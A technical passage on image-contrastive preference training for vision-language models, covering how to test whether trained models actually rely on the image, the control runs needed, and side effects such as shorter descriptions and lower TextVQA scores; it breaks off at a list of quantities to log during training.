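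The negative logarithm of this is the image-preference term with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. It is a small version of the contrastive loss used to train CLIP to match images with captions. The probabilities sum to one over the two images instead of over all possible answers, so DPO's partition function does not appear. Contrastive learning also allows scores other than log-probabilities, so the score can include $\beta$ and the reference model.

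This goal is different from DPO's. In the two-answer example, the ideal model gives the first answer a probability of 0.73 under the true image and 0.77 under the other. If we used these probabilities to decide which image the answer describes, we would slightly favor the wrong one. A model can therefore be ideal by DPO's standard and still be bad at matching answers to images, an ability that someone who cares about visual grounding may want for its own sake.

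Nobody seems to have published this argument as a reply to the objection, but two papers come close. Wu and colleagues describe their objective only as "inspired by" DPO and don't claim to derive it. Feng and colleagues go further. They base their measure of an image's contribution on earlier work in contrastive learning and justify the image term by the gap it widens. Their final loss then drops the reference model and the sigmoid:

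$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ 1.5 - [h(m, y_w) - h(m, y_l)]\big) + 0.2 \max\big(0,\ 4.5 - [h(m, y_w) - h(m', y_w)]\big)$$

Here $h$ is the average log-probability per token. Each part of the loss stops training on a pair once its gap reaches the target. For the image part, the average token would have to be about 90 times as probable under the true image, so it probably almost never stops.

The partition-function objection doesn't apply to this loss, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 3.02. Each of the loss's two parts also raised the score on its own, one to 2.44 and the other to 2.81. The table appears to give 2.44 for the image part, though the accompanying text can be read the other way round.

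The contrastive justification has its own condition, that both images be equally likely beforehand to be the right one. Cropped or noisy rejected images violate this condition. Swapping the roles of two undamaged images satisfies it, because each is then the right one half the time.

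## Testing whether the trained model relies on the image

Most published results for image-contrastive training show that the model hallucinates less. This can also happen when its answers contain fewer claims, so it does not prove that the answers depend more on the image, although papers often treat it as proof.

Suppose that 5% of the objects a model mentions are not in the image, independently of each other. If the model names ten objects per description, about 40% of its descriptions contain at least one hallucination. If it names only six, the figure falls to 26%, although the model is just as likely to be wrong about each object.

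Something like this may have happened to Bunny-v1.0-3B. On AMBER, Wang and colleagues found that mDPO lowered the model's hallucination rate, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so leaving out objects can't explain that model's lower hallucination rate.

An answer depends on the image if changing the relevant part of the image changes the answer in the right direction. The tests below start with the check that is easiest to run and end with the hallucination benchmarks.

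### The log-probability gap on held-out pairs

The test needs a few hundred pairs of images, set aside before training, that differ in a stated detail and have a correct answer for each image. The pairs should come from a different source than the training images, or at least be made with a different editing method. Otherwise the model can do well by recognizing the style of the edits.

If $y$ is right for image $m$ and $y'$ is right for $m'$, compute

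$$G = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m')\big] + \big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, m') - \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, m)\big]$$

Using both answers, as S-VCO's loss does, cancels a general preference for either answer and a tendency to reject images that look edited.

The test compares the median of $G$ and the share of pairs with $G > 0$ before and after training. The share is more trustworthy, because a model can double $G$ just by becoming more confident, without changing any answer. A positive $G$ doesn't mean that the model answers correctly. If the log-odds of "blonde" over "black" are 3 under one image and 1 under the other, $G$ is 2, but the model answers "blonde" both times.

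For long answers without a counterpart, *To See or To Please* (2026) measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token distributions with the real image and with a blinded one, averaged over the 30% of positions where they differ most. Using only these positions keeps words that would be likely with any image from diluting the score. But the score measures only how much the image affects the predictions, not whether it improves them, so a model that truthfully says it can't see a picture also scores high.

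### Removing or exchanging the image

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the image because models can answer many benchmark questions without one. In *MIRAGE* (2026), four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks without the images.

It helps to run each question three times: with its own image, with no image, and with another image that should change the answer. Accuracy with the right image is the first result to check. If it hasn't risen but the gap between the first two runs has grown, the model may just have become worse at answering without an image.

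*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of test with 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes, where the expected answer is wrong. One image shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models say 114, the correct result.

Each model first answers the questions without the image. It then sees the image and retries only the questions it got wrong. The prior adherence rate is the share of these questions on which the model repeats its earlier answer. It was 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 43% for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

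Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but their overall scores are more encouraging. Within the open model families, the rate fell at almost every increase in size. In InternVL3.5, for instance, it fell from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion.

Because the filter depends on the model, training can change which questions remain. A fair before-and-after comparison should use only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong without the image.

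Exchanging an object gives a more specific test. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took POPE questions about objects that really are in the photograph. They covered the object with a black box, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated, and counted how often models still said it was there:

| Model | Original image | Object covered | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
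| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 74% | 35% |

None of these models had image-contrastive training, so the last column gives a baseline for anyone who trains them that way. Replacing the object is a better test than covering it with a box, because a box leaves some doubt about what is behind it. Lan and colleagues also tried masking only the object's pixels, but this leaves its outline visible, and a black shape like a fire hydrant is still evidence of a hydrant.

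They also compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Covering or replacing the object usually made "no" more likely relative to "yes", but often not by enough to change the answer. The models did use the image, since their accuracy was close to chance without one, but they seem to have relied largely on the general scene. Removing a random 75% of the image tokens lowered POPE accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

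### Questions with two images

In the next test, the model answers the same question about both images of a counterfactual pair and gets credit only if both answers are right. This distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that has learned to answer "no" regardless of it.

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs. One image in each pair shows a fire hydrant and the other doesn't, and the question is whether there is one. Both training runs cut the number of false "yes" answers in half:

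| | Before training | Cautious run | Grounded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the hydrant, "no" without | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| "Yes" both times | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| "No" both times | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| "No" with the hydrant, "yes" without | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False "yes" answers | 61 | 31 | 31 |
| Accuracy on single images | 67% | 67% | 82% |
| Accuracy on pairs | 35% | 35% | 65% |

In the cautious run, the model's answers for 30 pairs changed from "yes" on both images to "no" on both. It now avoids 30 hallucinations but misses 30 real hydrants. Only the grounded run increases the number of pairs answered correctly on both images. The two runs would score the same on a test that used only the images without a hydrant.

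It is better to show the model the original and altered images one at a time. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that models often did worse on questions about whether an object exists when they received both images together.

A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. With 300 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. If only the first model is right on 40 pairs and only the second is right on 20, the difference of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors.

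### Free descriptions, with length held in check

Hallucination benchmarks come last because they are the hardest to interpret. Every hallucination rate should be accompanied by the length of the descriptions and the share of real objects they mention. Training doesn't always change the length much. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports an average of 164 tokens for LLaVA-1.6 on Object HalBench and 160 after DPO.

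If the descriptions do get shorter, there are several ways to correct for it:

- *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts hallucinated objects per 100 tokens. This is easy to compute, but it still favors short descriptions if errors become more common toward the end of long ones.
- *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) gives every method the same limit of 64, 80 or 128 new tokens. Its own method still wrote shorter captions within each limit, so the comparison wasn't fully matched.
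- *Less is More* (2024) includes baselines that only shorten the output, by cutting it off or by penalizing length, and compares both hallucinations and the share of real objects mentioned.

The last approach, cutting the untrained model's descriptions to the length of the trained model's, is the most useful here. Unless the trained model hallucinates less than this baseline and mentions at least as many real objects, its gain may come entirely from brevity.

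### The control runs

These tests show whether the model changed, but not which part of the training changed it. For that, train several runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data, learning rate and number of updates:

| Run | Loss | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | log-probability of the correct answers | the effect of seeing the data |
| DPO | response-preference term | the effect of comparing answers |
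| DPO with anchor | response-preference and anchor terms | the effect of keeping good answers probable |
| DPO with image term | response-preference and image-preference terms | the effect of comparing images, without an anchor |
| Full loss | all three terms | the combined effect |

Comparing the full loss with DPO plus the anchor gives the best estimate of the image term's effect, because the two runs differ only in that term. If there is money for only one control, it should be DPO plus the anchor. Wang and colleagues' ablation has the same layout apart from the supervised run, but they scored it only on hallucination benchmarks. Training with the anchor alone or the image term alone is less useful, because neither uses the rejected answers, which show the model what a bad answer looks like. Running DPO without the images is a worthwhile extra, because it shows how much the model learns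 from the text of the answer pairs.

If the second image in each pair has its own correct answer, every run should train on that image and its answer. Supervised training should include both images, and DPO should compare the two answers under each image. Otherwise the run with the full loss has the advantage of more images and more correct answers.

Checkpoints and loss weights should be chosen on separate validation pairs, with a rule fixed in advance. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, the study of models that read microscope slides, used a sensible rule. The researchers chose the setting whose answers changed most between paired slides, among those whose accuracy was not significantly below the control's.

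### S-VCO's gains by visual dependence

Wu and colleagues tested whether their objective, S-VCO, improves scores most on the benchmarks that depend most on the image. They removed the images from each benchmark and measured the percentage drop in LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's score before S-VCO training. They then plotted the improvement from training against this drop.

S-VCO's gains were larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image, and this trend was steeper than for DPO or mDPO. On ScienceQA, where images improved the untrained model's score by only about 4%, S-VCO slightly lowered accuracy, from 74.8 to 73.9. On MMHalBench, MM-Vet and LLaVABench, which depend heavily on the image, it raised scores by 20%, 7% and 14%. Supervised training on the same images and answers showed the opposite trend and did worst on the benchmarks that depend most on the image.

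S-VCO would produce this pattern if it made the model rely more on the image, but the pattern could also partly reflect better-written answers. The three benchmarks that depend most on the image all ask for free-form answers, which a language model grades. Most of the others have short or multiple-choice answers, where guessing limits how far the score can fall without an image. Training on the same data with DPO, which never compares images directly, raised the LLaVABench score by 12%, nearly as much as S-VCO did.

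The gains on MMVP and CV-Bench are harder to explain by writing style. S-VCO improved scores by 6% on MMVP and 5% on CV-Bench, compared with 3% and 2% for DPO on the same data. A more direct test would have also run the trained models without the images, to see whether their scores dropped more than the untrained model's.

### Descriptions of missing objects

Yang and colleagues built the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH) from their hallucination-inducing images, photographs in which models describe an object that has been masked out. They collected such images for LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen models and kept about 800 that misled all of them.

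MOH has two tasks. In one, the model answers whether the masked object is visible. In the other, it describes the image, and a program checks whether the description mentions the object. These are the shares of wrong answers and of descriptions with the missing object:

| | 7B, false "yes" | 7B, false mention | 13B, false "yes" | 13B, false mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
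| DPO | – | – | 46.2% | 35.0% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Re-Align | 49.9% | 49.0% | 39.4% | 51.1% |
| SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% | 56.8% | 36.5% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

After mDPO training, the 7B model stopped mentioning the missing object in many descriptions, but its answers to direct questions hardly changed. The drop of 1.5 points is about 12 images out of 800. The model seems to have learned to leave out doubtful objects more than to detect their absence. Alternatively, mDPO may have improved the model's use of the image, but only for long answers, which make up much of the training data.

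On the 13B model, mDPO lowered false "yes" answers by 24 points. Yang and colleagues see this as a strength of methods that compare images, and Re-Align did even better. But DPO without any image comparison did about as well as mDPO on the direct questions and much better on descriptions. The DPO run used different training data, so it isn't a proper control, but it shows that a large drop doesn't require an image term.

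MOH also doesn't separate caution from better vision, because "no" is always the right answer. A model that said "no" to everything would get a perfect score on the direct questions. Asking the same questions about the unmasked originals would fix this by making the benchmark a paired test. The benchmark also contains only images on which LLaVA-1.5 made errors, so almost any change to that model is likely to lower its error rate somewhat.

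### Whole-slide pathology

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* makes the most careful attempt to separate the sources of a model's accuracy. It covers whole-slide images, which are tissue scans that can contain billions of pixels. In a first experiment, the researchers asked 17 models about metastasis in 129 lymph node slides. They gave each model a blank image, the whole slide, or the region an expert had marked as the lesion. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

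A model can answer correctly because it saw the patient or the question during training (contamination), because it relies on a prior, such as which diagnosis is most common for a cancer type, or because it uses the evidence in the slide. The study deals with each of these differently.

The researchers built CleanSlide, a benchmark of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides. The training and test sets share no patients, questions or hospitals. Separating hospitals matters because a simple classifier can tell which hospital a slide came from using its image features. The overlap is severe in older benchmarks, and one public training set contains 92% of the patients in a popular test set. The researchers also rewrote questions that gave away the answer and correct options that stood out by their length.

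A language model without the slides still answers 41% of the questions correctly. The researchers kept these questions because pathologists also use knowledge of what is common, but they report results on harder subsets too. One contains the 13,717 test questions that a vote of three models got wrong without the slide. Another contains the 2,501 that all seven models in a larger group got wrong without it. The smaller subset is unfair to the models that helped to select it, because a model that gives the same answer with the slide as without it is always wrong there. SlideChat, one of the seven, scores 9% on this subset, well below chance.

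**Evidence.** The main measure is evidence-weighted accuracy:

$$\text{EWA} = A_{\text{image}} \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blind}}}{1 - A_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

Here $A_{\text{image}}$ and $A_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with the slide and with a blank image on the 13,717 questions. The fraction is the share of blind mistakes that the slide corrects, in net terms. The researchers' own model, PairSlide, scored 67.35% with the slide and 57.76% without. The slide thus made up 9.59 of a possible 42.24 points, or 22.7%, and multiplying by 0.6735 gives an EWA of 15.3%. The best published model reached 2.8% among those that read whole slides and 4.3% overall. (The abstract describes the 15.3% as a gain from image evidence, but the actual gain in accuracy is 9.6 points.)

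Two more measures use pairs of slides for which the same question has different answers. Sensitivity is the total change in the answer probabilities between the two slides, and it ranges from 0 to 2. Directional accuracy is the share of changed answers that change in the right direction, where chance is 50%.

### What Pair-DPO changed

The training method, Pair-DPO, uses two real slides from different patients with the same type of cancer and the same hospital. One patient's report records a finding, such as necrosis, and the other's records its absence. In the notation used for the other objectives, the loss is

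$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y), \hat r(m', y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m', y'), \hat r(m, y')\big)$$

This method uses the image-preference term in both directions, which is S-VCO without the no-image input. The slides aren't edited, so the model has no editing traces to learn from, and matching them by hospital keeps it from using staining or scanner differences to infer the answer. Training also adds the ordinary supervised loss on the correct answers, which plays much the same role as an anchor.

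All runs in the comparison started from the same supervised model and lasted 2,000 steps. The mDPO runs made their rejected slides by removing the relevant parts of the tissue:

| | EWA | Directional accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.072 |
| Supervised loss only | 12.6% | 60.5% | 0.084 |
| Supervised loss and mDPO pairs | 13.9% | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| Supervised loss and Pair-DPO | 15.3% | 65.5% | 0.108 |
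| mDPO pairs only | 13.9% | 57.7% | 0.067 |
| Pair-DPO only | 16.7% | 64.8% | 0.190 |

Pair-DPO did best on all three measures. The differences in sensitivity are clear, but the 95% intervals for EWA and directional accuracy overlap. Most of PairSlide's evidence use was present before Pair-DPO, which raised EWA by less than 3 points from 12.7.

Training on mDPO pairs alone didn't raise sensitivity. The researchers suggest that the model learned to spot the missing tissue instead of comparing findings. This supports the objection that models learn shortcuts from corrupted images, at least for slides. But the mDPO pairs also lacked a second slide with its own correct answer, so the corruption may not be the only reason sensitivity didn't rise.

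The sensitivity is still very low. A value of 0.108 means that swapping the slide for one with the opposite finding moves only about 5% of the probability from one answer to another. Some of this insensitivity is unavoidable, because a report describes the whole specimen but a slide shows only one section of it.

### Tests on newer models

Few studies have tested image-contrastive training in this way on models released in 2025 or later. The broadest test is in the same pathology study, which also applied Pair-DPO to eight general models. The study used NaturalBench, a benchmark of ordinary photographs. Each group in the benchmark has two questions and two images, and each question has a different answer for each image. A model gets credit for a group only if all four answers are right, so a model that ignores the images scores zero.

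The training set had 1,886 pairs and the test set 585 complete groups, with no images in common. The supervised control had the same data and number of updates:

| | Groups right, untrained | Supervised | Pair-DPO | Sensitivity, supervised | Sensitivity, Pair-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% | 0.90 | 1.06 |
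| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 1.18 | 1.28 |

Ordinary training on the correct answers accounted for 8.6 of the nearly 10 points that Qwen3-VL-8B gained. Without this supervised control, the whole gain would seem to come from Pair-DPO. On all four models from 2025, including Qwen3-VL-4B, Pair-DPO added less than one point to the supervised result, but it added more on the two older LLaVA models.

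Sensitivity rose more consistently, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model uses the image better. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 for each image, its sensitivity is 1.2. If those probabilities rise to 0.9, its sensitivity rises to 1.6, even though its answers stay the same. When sensitivity rises and accuracy stays the same, the model may therefore mostly have become more confident.

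The choice of second image also affected this score. When the second image was a retrieved photograph, which may have the same correct answer as the first image, the score was lower than the supervised control's on seven of the eight models.

Cui and colleagues' edited images gave Qwen3.5-9B a larger gain, about 11 points on MMVP. Their loss compared answers as well as images, so we can't tell which comparison helped without a DPO run on the same edited data.

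*Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports that its method substantially improves Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples whose answers depend heavily on the image. One step of the method, adding hard negatives to DPO, raised the POPE score by 2 points. But a higher POPE score is weak evidence that a model uses fine detail, because models lose little accuracy on POPE when most of the image tokens are removed.

Ma and colleagues used ViSiP-Bench to test a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained with NaPO, a preference-training method that teaches the model to prefer answers based on the image over answers based on expectation. The model kept the answer it gave without the image on 37% of questions, down from 43% without NaPO. Their own method lowered this to 35% by training only on sentences about rare scenes, with no images. A model can therefore follow the image more often because training has weakened its expectations,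 even if it has learned nothing new about seeing.

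## What the training can damage, and how to notice

A model can rely more on the image after training and still become less useful. It may describe less of the image, read signs less accurately, or give correct answers a lower probability. Hallucination scores can improve at the same time, so anyone who checks only those scores will miss the damage.

### Penalties on statements that are still true

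The image-preference term treats the answer as a whole. It pushes down the probability of every word under the rejected image, whether or not the word has become false. Suppose a caption makes four statements, and an edit removes the fire hydrant so that one of them becomes false. Here are two ways for training to lower the caption's log-probability under the edited image by 8, assuming that nothing changes under the true image:

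| Statement | True of the edited image? | Change, run C | Change, run D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus is parked at the curb | yes | 0 | −2 |
| A man is waiting next to it | yes | 0 | −2 |
| There is a fire hydrant on the corner | no | −8 | −2 |
| The street is wet | yes | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | −8 | −8 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, both runs have a margin of 0.8 and an image-preference loss of 0.371. In run C, the model has learned to check for the hydrant, but in run D, every statement has become about a seventh as probable under the edited image, including the three that describe that image correctly.

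The outcome in run D is less likely when the edit is small, because the model processes the words about the bus in almost the same way for both images. The gradients from those words nearly cancel, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the words about the hydrant. A crop changes much more of the input, so the gradients cancel less, even for words about objects that remain in view.

Yang and colleagues argue that penalizing true statements has two costs. The model becomes reluctant to give details, so its descriptions get shorter. It also loses useful knowledge from its earlier training, which it needs when the image is unclear. They make this argument to explain what happened when they added their hallucination-inducing images (HIIs) to SENTINEL's data and used them as rejected images. The last column is HII-DPO, their own method, which trains on pairs of answers and never compares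 images. Lower is better in the first row, and higher is better in the others:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | SENTINEL | SENTINEL with HIIs | HII-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | 52.7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | 78.5 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 33.8 |

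Adding the HIIs lowered all four general scores, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how long the descriptions were or how many real objects they mentioned, so the claim about brevity is an inference. The claim about lost knowledge is also an inference, although the drop on ScienceQA fits it, because images help little on that benchmark.

Penalties on true statements are not the only possible cause. The run with HIIs had more data as well as a new loss term, and HII-DPO shows a similar trade-off without comparing images. When Yang and colleagues generated HII-DPO's training answers with four prompts per image instead of three, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> improved from 4.0 to 2.9, but ScienceQA accuracy fell from 68.6 to 67.5. HII-DPO can also shorten descriptions. In three of the published examples, its descriptions have three, five and three sentences, while the untrained model's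 have five, six and five.

You can test for run D directly if you know which words an edit made false. The test compares the log-probability per token under the edited image before and after training, on a few hundred held-out pairs, with the false words and the remaining words measured separately. If the remaining words have also become much less probable, the model is learning to assign low probability to the whole description instead of just the false words.

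### Scoring the changed words and rewriting the answer

One remedy is to compute the implicit reward from only the words that the edit makes false. If $D$ is the set of their positions, the reward becomes

$$\hat r_D(m, y) = \beta \sum_{t \in D} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t}) \big]$$

In the example, $D$ covers the statement about the hydrant, and the loss no longer directly affects the other three statements. The sum now has far fewer terms, so $\beta$ may need retuning.

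Deng and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in the single-image part of IC-VCO. The scoring raised the average over five benchmarks by only 0.25 points. HallusionBench's three scores rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, while accuracy fell by 2.1 points on AMBER's questions about relations and by 0.7 on BLINK.

The benefit could be larger for the image-preference term. IC-VCO compares two closely matched answers under the same image, so any words before the first difference have the same probabilities on both sides and cancel anyway. They don't cancel exactly in the image-preference term, where the two sides have different images. Deng and colleagues also trained mDPO with this scoring on their edited data, but they don't report a run without it.

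This remedy requires a record of what changed. Edited pairs can include one, but random cropping doesn't show which statements have become false. Scoring one sentence at a time is a coarser option. For HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues generated pairs of answers that are identical up to a certain sentence and then differ. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 4.0 with these pairs and 12.5 with pairs of whole responses, while ScienceQA accuracy was 68.6 with the sentence pairs and 67.5 with whole responses. The sentence method also produced several pairs per image instead of one, so the narrower scoring may explain only part of the gain.

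Another remedy is to write a correct answer for the edited image and train on that too. The new answer should keep the statements about the bus, the man and the wet street, and change only the one about the hydrant. In a two-sided objective such as S-VCO, training then lowers the probability of the three true statements under the edited image as part of the old answer and raises it as part of the new one. These two effects start with equal weight and roughly cancel.

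This works only if the new answer stays close to the old one, as in Deng and colleagues' edited pairs. If the new answer mentions only the empty corner, the model again learns to say less about the edited image.

### Losses on TextVQA and other general benchmarks

The most worrying drops are on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. Yang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 58.2 to 47.3 after mDPO and to 48.0 after Re-Align. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 61.2 to 55.7 after mDPO and to 53.3 after Re-Align. None of the other six methods they compared on the 7B model lowered accuracy by more than 3.1 points.

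The result for Re-Align conflicts with the one its developers reported. In Xing and colleagues' evaluation, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.55 with the image-preference term and 58.24 with DPO alone, so the image term did no harm there.

A difference in prompts may explain some of the gap. LLaVA's standard TextVQA script adds text to the prompt that a separate program has read from the image, and the model scores much lower without it. If the untrained model had this text and the models trained with mDPO and Re-Align did not, the comparison would show a large drop even if training had changed nothing. The 7B scores fit this explanation, because Wu and colleagues measured 46.4 for the same untrained model. The 13B scores fit it less well, because they fell by only 5.5 to 7.9 points.

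Wu and colleagues' own results are better evidence, because they evaluated every model themselves:

| TextVQA accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 58.6 |
| DPO, usual data | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| mDPO, usual data with crops | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| DPO, MVC | 49.4 | 59.8 |
| mDPO, MVC | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| S-VCO, MVC | 49.2 | 60.3 |

On LLaVA-1.5, mDPO with crops lost 4.7 points, while DPO gained 2.8 on the same preference data, so the loss probably comes from mDPO's added terms or the crops rather than the answers. S-VCO also compares images and gained as much as DPO, so the loss isn't a general effect of comparing images. The result for mDPO on MVC is weak evidence because that run used a very low learning rate. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, every method scored slightly above the untrained model.

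The crops could cause this damage if some still contain the sign that the answer quotes, because training would then lower the probability of reading the sign correctly. Or the model may now give long answers where the benchmark expects one or two words. Reading a sample of the answers that have become wrong and counting how many contain the right word can help distinguish these causes.

Ordinary DPO can also reduce a model's general skills. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered InternVL3-14B's POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9, and the 8B version's accuracy on RealworldQA from 71.2% to 68.2%. A drop after image-contrastive training is therefore hard to attribute to the image contrast without a DPO run on the same data for comparison.

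It is worth choosing a few general benchmarks before training, including one for reading text and one for counting or judging position, and running them with identical prompts on the untrained model, the DPO control and the full method. If only the full method scores below the untrained model, the rejected images are the first thing to change.

### Descriptions that leave out more

After mDPO training, Bunny-v1.0-3B left more real objects out of its descriptions. Wang and colleagues call this loss of coverage minor compared with the drop in hallucinations. Their scores allow a rough check of this. Multiplying AMBER's Cover score by CHAIR / (1 − CHAIR) estimates how many absent objects a model mentions for every 100 annotated objects. It is only an estimate, because both scores are averages over many images:

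| Per 100 annotated objects | Real objects mentioned | Absent objects mentioned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 75.6 | 8.2 |
| with DPO | 74.1 | 6.4 |
| with mDPO | 67.4 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 4.1 |
| with DPO | 55.1 | 3.8 |
| with mDPO | 52.4 | 2.4 |

Bunny mentioned 11% fewer real objects. If its error rate per object had stayed the same, the absent ones would have fallen to about 7.3. They fell to 3.5, so writing less doesn't explain the whole improvement. But compared with DPO, mDPO removed about three absent objects and seven real ones, which may not be a good trade for someone who relies on the description.

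On LLaVA, mDPO removed 1.4 absent objects and 2.7 real ones compared with DPO. A comparison with the untrained model alone would not show the loss of real objects. Newer models can lose coverage too; for example, Qwen2-VL-7B's Cover score fell by about 10 points with JoMPO.

The simplest safeguard is to choose checkpoints by coverage as well as by hallucination rate. Another is to change the training data. HII-DPO trains only on images with an object missing, and the rejected answer mentions something that isn't there. Adding the original images, with answers that mention the object, should also teach the model when to mention it. Yang and colleagues didn't test how this affects coverage.

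### When the answer loses probability under both images

The image-preference loss can fall while a correct answer becomes less probable under both the true image and the rejected image, as in run B of the worked example. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the preferred and rejected answers as an important cause of the preferred answer's falling probability in ordinary DPO. When two answers share most of their words, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. An image-preference comparison uses the same answer with both images, and a careful edit leaves the images nearly identical too, so the best hard negatives may need an anchor the most.

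A decline in the implicit reward of the preferred answers can be easy to miss if only the margin is plotted. Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 pairs of answers, using ordinary DPO and their own method, ACPO. Under DPO, the reward of the preferred answers rose at first, declined after about step 1,000 and ended near 2. Under ACPO, it ended near 10. But the margins were similar, at about 27 for DPO and 30 for ACPO.

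They describe the decline as a collapse, which is too strong. A reward of 2 is still positive, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it means the preferred answers' log-probability was on average about 20 higher than before training. Even so, the POPE score fell below the untrained model's, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. A steady fall in the reward from its peak is therefore a warning, even if the reward stays above zero.

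ACPO multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r(y_w) - \alpha\, \hat r(y_l) \big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \tau}{\hat r(y_l)}$$

The target $\tau$ is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two answers. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. For two ten-token answers, $\tau = 2$. If their rewards are 1 and −2, then $\alpha = 0.5$.

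In this example, DPO would push the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with a weight of 0.05 each. ACPO gives the preferred answer a weight of 0.12 and the rejected answer 0.06. The push on the rejected answer is therefore slightly stronger than in DPO, although Huang and colleagues describe their method as weakening it. It is weaker only relative to the push on the preferred answer, which is twice as strong. The same factor could scale the reward under a rejected image, but they tested it only on pairs of answers.

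mDPO's anchor is simpler and has more evidence behind it for image-contrastive training. Deng and colleagues' ablation on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B shows what happens without it:

| | Untrained | IC-VCO without anchors | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five benchmarks | 59.14 | 61.15 | 63.35 |
| AMBER, attributes | 79.97 | 77.81 | 82.24 |
| AMBER, object presence | 89.03 | 90.90 | 92.73 |
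| AMBER, relations | 74.51 | 73.56 | 70.47 |
| CRPE, object presence | 92.01 | 89.83 | 94.15 |
| BLINK | 45.13 | 46.61 | 49.44 |

Without the anchors, the average still rose, but accuracy on attributes and on CRPE's questions about objects fell below the untrained model's. You would miss this damage by looking only at the average. Accuracy on relations, however, was about 3 points higher without the anchors. The damage also depends on the model. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO, which has no anchor, improved both of the scores that fell here.

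Adding more anchors can increase hallucination. Wang and colleagues tried extra anchors that push the reward below zero for the rejected answer and for the preferred answer under the rejected (cropped) image. On Bunny, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> worsened from 27.0 with the standard anchor to 29.3 with the extra anchor for the rejected answer, and to 34.7 with both extra anchors. Pushing harder against a good answer under a cropped image seems to do more harm than good.

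### What to log during training

A training log should record these quantities separately, preferably on held-out pairs:

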